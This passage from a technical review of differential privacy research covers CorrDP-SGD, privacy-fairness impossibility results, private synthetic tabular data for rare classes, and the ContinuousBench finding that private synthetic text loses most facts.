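An attacker who starts at 50% could become 95% sure that the insensitive feature is 2. Because the two features are only loosely related, this would raise the attacker's confidence that the sensitive feature is yes from 50% to 65%. The standard guarantee at ε = 1 would allow it to rise to 73%. The weaker protection makes sense if only the sensitive feature matters. If people also want to keep the other feature secret, they lose most of the protection for it, and at d = 0 they have none.

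CorrDP-SGD applies this idea to training. It suits models such as linear and logistic regression, where each parameter belongs mainly to one feature. Suppose m_s of the m features are sensitive. The variance of the noise on parameter i is

σᵢ² = σ² if feature i is sensitive,
σᵢ² = σ² · max(dᵢ, m_s²/m²) if it is not.

Here σ² is the variance that standard private training would use. A feature with dᵢ = 1/3 gets noise with 58% of the usual standard deviation. The term m_s²/m² sets a minimum noise level because a sensitive feature also has a small effect on the other parameters. With 10 sensitive features out of 100, the minimum is 10% of the usual standard deviation. In a neural network, only the first layer gets less noise, because later layers mix all the features together.

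The accuracy cost here is the increase in the model's average error on its training data. For n records, standard private training has a cost of order √m/(nε), and CorrDP-SGD reduces this to order √m_s/(nε). With 10 sensitive features out of 100, the ratio of the two costs is √10, or about 3.2, ignoring constant factors. This reduction requires the values of dᵢ to add up to no more than about m_s, so the 90 insensitive features can have an average dᵢ of at most about 0.11. At that limit, the total noise vector becomes 2.2 times shorter, not 3.2 times.

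The condition is strict because dᵢ in the general theorem measures what all the insensitive features together reveal about the sensitive ones, and 90 features that each reveal little can together reveal a lot. The paper allows a separate dᵢ for each feature only if neighboring datasets can differ in just one insensitive feature at a time, which gives a weaker privacy guarantee.

The researchers compared CorrDP with standard DP-SGD, a method that adds no noise for insensitive features, and a model that drops the sensitive features and adds no noise. On 2,000 synthetic records with 10 sensitive features out of 100, CorrDP always beat standard DP-SGD and the model without the sensitive features, by a wider margin at small ε. It came close to the method that adds no noise for insensitive features.

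CorrDP also beat standard DP-SGD on four real datasets. For predicting income, a non-private model was 83% accurate, and CorrDP lost less than four percentage points at ε between 0.2 and 0.5. On records of Norwegian patients with infections, the non-private model was 69% accurate, and CorrDP did about as well as the method that adds no noise to insensitive features. The researchers balanced these records by creating artificial patients, interpolating between real ones. That step had no privacy protection, so the experiment tests the accuracy of the training method but not the privacy of the whole procedure.

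The choice of sensitive features in these experiments is questionable.

| Dataset | Features treated as insensitive | Label treated as public |
|---|---|---|
| US incomes | Race, gender, type of employer, survey weight | Whether income reaches $50,000 |
| Norwegian patients | Sex, episode number | Whether the patient survived |
| Taiwanese credit cards | Sex, education, marital status, age | Whether the customer defaulted |
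| Medical costs | Sex, smoking, region | Amount billed to insurance |

For the first three datasets, the researchers followed an earlier paper's division of the features into sensitive and insensitive. Many people would object to having their race or smoking habits classed as insensitive. Treating the labels as public is a bigger problem, since a patient's death or a customer's default may be the most sensitive fact in the record. CorrDP does this because changing a label could affect every feature, which would bring back the standard guarantee and remove the gain.

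CorrDP also needs values for dᵢ. If these are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them from the private data and add a safety margin. This doubles δ, and the estimation can be slow when there are many features. At the same ε, CorrDP and standard DP-SGD provide different guarantees, so part of CorrDP's gain in accuracy comes from protecting less.

### Which groups bear the cost

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between groups of people. In *SoK*, a review of research on this problem, Yao and Juarez report that private training can widen existing accuracy gaps between demographic groups, for reasons researchers do not yet fully understand. Noise can do similar harm outside machine learning. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) cites evidence that when officials use noisy census data to allocate resources, some groups can suffer more than others.

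Differential privacy conflicts with some definitions of fairness but not others. Some early work on fair algorithms required similar outputs for similar people, which is mathematically close to differential privacy. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) studied a different standard, which compares error rates between groups. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee differential privacy with δ = 0, exactly equal true positive rates for two groups, and better accuracy than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer.

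For example, suppose a bank uses a classifier to approve loans. The true positive rate is the share of applicants it approves among those who would repay. Each of two groups has five people who would repay, and the classifier approves four in each, so both rates are 80%. If one approved person in the first group is replaced with someone who would also repay but whom the classifier rejects, that group's rate falls to 60% while the other group's stays at 80%.

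Because the two datasets are neighbors, a training algorithm that produces this classifier half the time on the first must, at ε = 1, produce it at least 18% of the time on the second, where it is unfair. The same argument applies to any classifier that approves some people and rejects others. Only a constant classifier has equal rates on every dataset, so an algorithm that must always be exactly fair can produce only constant classifiers. More data would not remove the conflict, which Cummings and her coauthors showed can arise even when the algorithm knows the exact distribution of the population.

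Allowing a small gap between the groups does not help if the algorithm must never exceed it. Changing more records one at a time eventually produces a dataset on which the classifier approves everyone who would repay in one group and nobody in the other. Each change lowers the probability that the algorithm outputs this classifier by a factor of at most e^ε, so the probability never reaches zero, although after 20 changes at ε = 1 it can fall to about two billionths of its original value.

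Cummings and colleagues also proved that a private algorithm can learn an accurate classifier that is approximately fair with high probability, and they gave an efficient algorithm that does so. The impossibility result rules out perfect equality in every case, which few organizations would expect from a trained model.

The size of the smallest group limits how closely a private algorithm can equalize true positive rates. Each rate is a mean, so privacy noise distorts it more in a small group. At ε = 0.1, Laplace noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points for a group with 10,000 people who would repay and 28 points for one with 50. With an error of 28 points, an algorithm could not reliably distinguish between approving 60% and 80% of those 50 people.

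Other researchers have studied the case where δ is above zero, which the 2019 theorem does not cover. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two algorithms that combine privacy with equalized odds, a standard that compares both true and false positive rates. They found a milder trade-off when the classifier is allowed to use people's group membership in its decisions, which anti-discrimination rules may forbid. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) also allows a positive δ, but it proves that requiring privacy and fairness together can make algorithms inaccurate. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, argues that the field has concentrated on the trade-off between privacy and accuracy and neglected fairness.

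Cummings returned to the subject in "Relationships between Differential Privacy and Algorithmic Fairness," a chapter in *Differential Privacy in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an open-access textbook edited by Ferdinando Fioretto and Pascal Van Hentenryck. The book's web page lists the chapter under policy and social values.

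## Private synthetic data as training data

Each new model that a developer trains on the same private records uses up more of the privacy budget. With synthetic data, the developer uses the budget only once, to train a differentially private generator that models the records, and then draws artificial records from it. Drawing is post-processing, so the developer can take any number of records, share them freely and train any number of models on them without weakening the privacy guarantee.

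Private synthetic data can also simplify training at large organizations. Bie and Syed (2025) point out in *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* that privacy guarantees add complexity to training pipelines that many groups maintain and use. With synthetic data, one group can handle privacy while the others keep their ordinary training code. Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024) describe in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* how Google applied the idea to safety classifiers that run on users' devices.

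The drawback is that anything the generator fails to learn is missing from every record it produces, and later training cannot restore it.

### Generating medical and census tables

An early attempt by Cummings and four coauthors was DP-auto-GAN, which Tantipongpipat, Waites and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Differentially Private Synthetic Mixed-Type Data Generation For Unsupervised Learning*. It handles tables that mix yes/no, categorical and numerical columns, and it trains in two phases:

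1. Compress. An autoencoder learns to reduce each record to a short list of numbers (the encoder's job) and to rebuild the record from that list (the decoder's job). It trains with DP-SGD.
2. Imitate. A generator turns random noise into short lists, and the decoder expands them into full records. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these from real records, while the generator learns to fool it. Only the discriminator sees real records in this phase, so only the discriminator needs DP-SGD.

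Compression helps because the generator has to imitate a short list of numbers instead of hundreds of columns. Tantipongpipat and colleagues also used a tighter method to add up the privacy losses of the two phases, which lowered the total ε by about 30%.

Cummings and her coauthors tested DP-auto-GAN on the records of 46,000 intensive-care patients, with 1,071 yes/no features each. At ε near 1, the share of patients with each feature was close to the real share for nearly all features. An earlier private method had done worse at ε between 96 and 231. As ε fell, predicting one feature from the others gradually worked less well on the synthetic records. The prediction test leaves out features so rare that the generator never produced them, which makes the results look better than they are.

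The researchers compared DP-auto-GAN with three other methods on census records of 48,000 adults, at ε between about 0.4 and 1.4. One of these methods, DP-SYN, preserved the relationships between features well but gave every synthetic record the same value for four features, including race, where the largest group makes up 85.5% of the real data. DP-auto-GAN generated records from the smaller racial groups as well.

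Other methods have since outperformed it on tabular data. In *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2024), Rosenblatt, Lut, Cummings and colleagues count "select-measure-project" methods among the best. These methods select informative statistics, such as the number of people in each combination of age group and income band, measure them with added noise, and fit a distribution to the noisy results. They use the privacy budget on well-chosen counts instead of thousands of noisy gradient steps.

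### When one class is rare

Rosenblatt and colleagues used private synthetic data to address a shortage of positive examples, a problem for models that detect fraud or rare diseases. If 3% of posts are spam, a classifier that never flags anything is 97% accurate but catches no spam.

A common remedy is to copy the rare examples until both classes are the same size. With 10,000 common and 1,000 rare records, this adds nine copies of each rare record. Replacing one rare record then changes ten rows of the training data, so a private algorithm run at ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 10.

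SMOTE, a popular refinement, creates new examples instead of copies. It takes a rare record, picks one of its k nearest rare neighbors at random and places a new record somewhere between the two. A single record can be a near neighbor of many others, so changing it can alter many of the new records. The maximum number of such neighbors grows exponentially with the number of features. In the paper's example, with 25 features, k = 5 and one new record for each rare one, a nominal ε of 1 becomes about 213. To bring the total back to 1, the analyst would have to run the private algorithm at an ε of about 0.005.

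The figure of 213 is probably too low. It comes from a version of the theorem that allows a positive δ, but the values used make δ greater than 1, which guarantees nothing. The version with δ = 0 gives about 1,100.

A third technique, bagging, trains many models on random subsamples and combines their predictions by majority vote. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that the random sampling alone gives a useless privacy guarantee, although earlier researchers had argued that it makes bagging private. Each random draw has a 1/n chance of picking a given person, so δ reaches 1/n after just one draw, which is too high.

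Private synthetic data avoids these problems because the privacy protection comes before the balancing. Once a private generator has learned the table's distribution, the analyst can use it to produce equal numbers of rare and common records without further privacy loss.

The generator still has to learn about the rare class from few people. The paper analyzes a simple case with one measurement per person, where both classes follow bell curves and the classifier's cutoff is halfway between their means. The privacy noise in the rare class's mean is inversely proportional to the number of rare records. If the number of common records stays fixed and the imbalance ratio rises from 10 to 100, the part of the error bound due to privacy grows about tenfold and the part due to sampling about threefold.

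For the experiments, Rosenblatt and colleagues chose eight datasets with 336 to 11,183 records, 6 to 32 features, and between 9 and 130 common records for each rare one. They compared four private methods at ε from 0.05 to 5:

- Balanced synthetic data did best on average. A select-measure-project method called GEM generated the data, and XGBoost, an ordinary decision-tree model, learned from it. This combination ranked first on seven of eight measures, with an average rank of about 1.5 out of 4.
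- Private logistic regression with extra weight on the rare class had the best average rank on the remaining measure, recall, which is the share of rare cases found. It beat the unweighted version on most measures suited to imbalanced data.
- A private transformer, a type of neural network, came last on seven of the eight measures. In a demonstration with two features at ε = 1, it labeled everything as common.

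The transformer might have done better with tuning, but the researchers avoided tuning any of the private models because tuning on private data also leaks information. GEM is slow and works only with a modest number of features, so they recommend weighted logistic regression for datasets with more features. Their experiments do not test that advice because the researchers chose only datasets that GEM could handle.

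### A test that requires new facts

Many of the records AI developers most want to use are text, such as clinical notes and users' messages. The usual way to make private synthetic text is to fine-tune a language model on the real documents with DP-SGD and have it write new ones. Researchers then train a second model on the synthetic documents to do a task such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

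In *ContinuousBench* (2026), Liu, Rosenblatt, Cummings and seven coauthors argue that high scores on such tasks prove little, because modern language models can already do many of them without further training, and others reward imitation of style. A much weaker model also often learns from text written by a strong one, so it may be benefiting from the stronger model's general ability rather than from the private documents.

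ContinuousBench pairs new documents with questions that a model can answer only after training on them. It has two tracks:

- Geminon is a fictional world of 600 creatures modeled on Pokémon. Articles in several styles describe their types, sizes and abilities, and each fact in the main test appears in about 200 records.
- The news track uses real articles published after the model's training data ends. At least 200 articles support the answer to each question in the main test. One question asks for the match referee at an India–Pakistan cricket match, which 648 articles support.

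The same model writes the synthetic text and then learns from it, so it gets no help from a stronger teacher model. The researchers used the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3.

Differential privacy allows learning a fact that 200 independent records share. An analyst who knew which fact to look for could count those records at ε = 10 by adding Laplace noise with a scale of only 0.1. The benchmark therefore tests whether current training methods can learn what the definition allows.

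The table gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model, with two standard tests for comparison.

| Test | No training | Private synthetic, ε = 10 | Private synthetic, ε = 100 | Non-private synthetic | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.2% | 95.9% | – | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Scores of conference reviews | 51.3% | 55.4% | – | 57.9% | 61.9% |
| Geminon | 1.1% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 92.5% | 96.4% |
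| News | 14.1% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |

At ε = 10, private synthetic text provides about 63% of the gain from real data on film reviews, 39% on conference reviews, 10% on news and 2% on Geminon. The non-private version provides more than 90% of the gain on both new tracks, so synthetic text as such is not the problem. Even ε = 100, a very weak privacy guarantee, recovers little of the lost gain.

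The ContinuousBench paper gives inconsistent figures for the private results. The table above uses its detailed results, but its main text gives 13.7% for Geminon and 20.6% for news at ε = 100, and 3.9% and 5.8% at ε = 10. A web summary of the project, also called *ContinuousBench* (2026), gives about 4% and 26% at ε = 100, in line with the detailed results. The difference matters most for news at ε = 10, where 5.8% would mean that the model did worse after training on private synthetic text than with no training.

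Private training did much better on news facts that appeared more often. In the next table, each row includes the questions in the rows below it.

| Articles supporting the answer | Questions | No training | Private synthetic, ε = 10 | Private synthetic, ε = 100 | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 200 | 560 | 14.1% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 70.4% |
| At least 400 | 266 | 14.7% | 25.2% | 36.5% | 83.5% |
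| At least 600 | 133 | 16.5% | 28.6% | 47.4% | 91.0% |
| At least 800 | 54 | 16.7% | 40.7% | 63.0% | 88.9% |

For facts that appear in at least 800 of the roughly 200,000 articles, private text at ε = 100 provides nearly two-thirds of the gain from real articles. The last row has only 54 questions, so its percentages could easily be off by ten points, but the trend is steady. The abstract's claim that private methods "generally fail" is more accurate for facts with a few hundred supporting records than for the most repeated ones. Geminon has no facts in the higher range, which may partly explain why its results are so poor.

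### Where the facts get lost

Private synthetic text may lose a fact because the generator never learns it, or because the generator learns it but does not reproduce it. To find out which, Liu and colleagues skipped the synthetic text and fine-tuned the question-answering model on the real documents with DP-SGD. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 4.3% on Geminon and 27.5% on news at ε = 100, barely better than with private synthetic text. Most of the loss therefore happens during private training, and a better way of sampling documents would not recover it.

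The generators did learn what the documents look like. MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other, is 0.87 between two separate parts of the real Geminon text. The larger model's synthetic Geminon text scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at ε = 10, while accuracy on the questions fell from 92.5% to 2.9%. On news, the MAUVE score fell further, from 0.74 to 0.43, so the private text lost some of its resemblance to the real text. It also lost most of its facts.

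Liu and colleagues suggest that the clipping step in DP-SGD causes the model to learn the common style of the documents but miss their facts. Unfamiliar names and numbers are hard for the model to predict, so they tend to produce large gradients, and clipping shrinks these the most.

Some of the results fit this explanation. The clipping limit was the same at ε = 10 and ε = 100, and the weaker privacy guarantee helped little. On Geminon, it closed only about a sixth of the gap between private and non-private training in how well the larger generator predicted real text. But both private runs also added noise, and the paper doesn't report a run with clipping but no noise, which would separate the two effects.

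Private Evolution, a popular method that avoids training the generator, did no better. A language model writes candidate documents, a private selection step keeps those most similar to the real ones, and the model paraphrases them for the next round. After training on the documents produced by ten rounds at ε = 10, the 1-billion-parameter model answered 0.2% of the Geminon questions correctly, down from 1.0% before training. Its accuracy on news fell from 9.6% to 9.2%.

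Selection is limited to what the model can already write, and the model had never encountered these facts. One of its news articles said that Taylor Swift was born in Swansea, Wales. The Private Evolution collections had 20,000 documents instead of about 200,000, but the learner processed the same total amount of text. Its accuracy on news generally fell during training, so a lack of documents is unlikely to be the main cause.

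### How far the result reaches

The experiments cover models of up to 4 billion parameters and the smallest of the benchmark's three dataset sizes. Noise matters less with more data, so the larger datasets might give better results at the same ε. The private runs used batches 16 times the ordinary size and about five times the computing, but the batches still held only about 512 records, so larger ones might help.

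The questions also test only factual recall. Private text may still be useful for tasks that depend on style or general patterns, as the results on conference reviews suggest. Liu and colleagues treat recall as a minimum requirement. They argue that a model trained on synthetic clinical notes should at least know the basic details of a condition that hundreds of the real notes describe.

Real archives may be harder than the benchmark, which assumes that the records supporting a fact are independent. In a hospital, 200 notes may all concern the same patient. The guarantee in these experiments covers only one record at a time, so protecting that patient requires user-level privacy, which would probably lower the accuracy further.

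Liu and colleagues plan a new release of ContinuousBench every quarter, because the ordinary training data of future models will include the old news. The project page lists only articles from September 2025, so the news track is not a reliable test for models trained on later text.

Newer methods still rely on the kinds of test that the benchmark was meant to replace. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (October 2026) uses language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to write private synthetic medical abstracts and conference reviews. Much smaller models then learn from this text to predict the next word or the reviewer's score. The reviews are from 2026, after all the models in the study were released, so the models cannot have seen them before. But neither task requires specific facts from the private documents, and the models that write the text are far stronger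 than those that learn from it. The method produced text closer to the private data than its rivals did, but the Geminon results show that a generator can do this while losing nearly all the facts.
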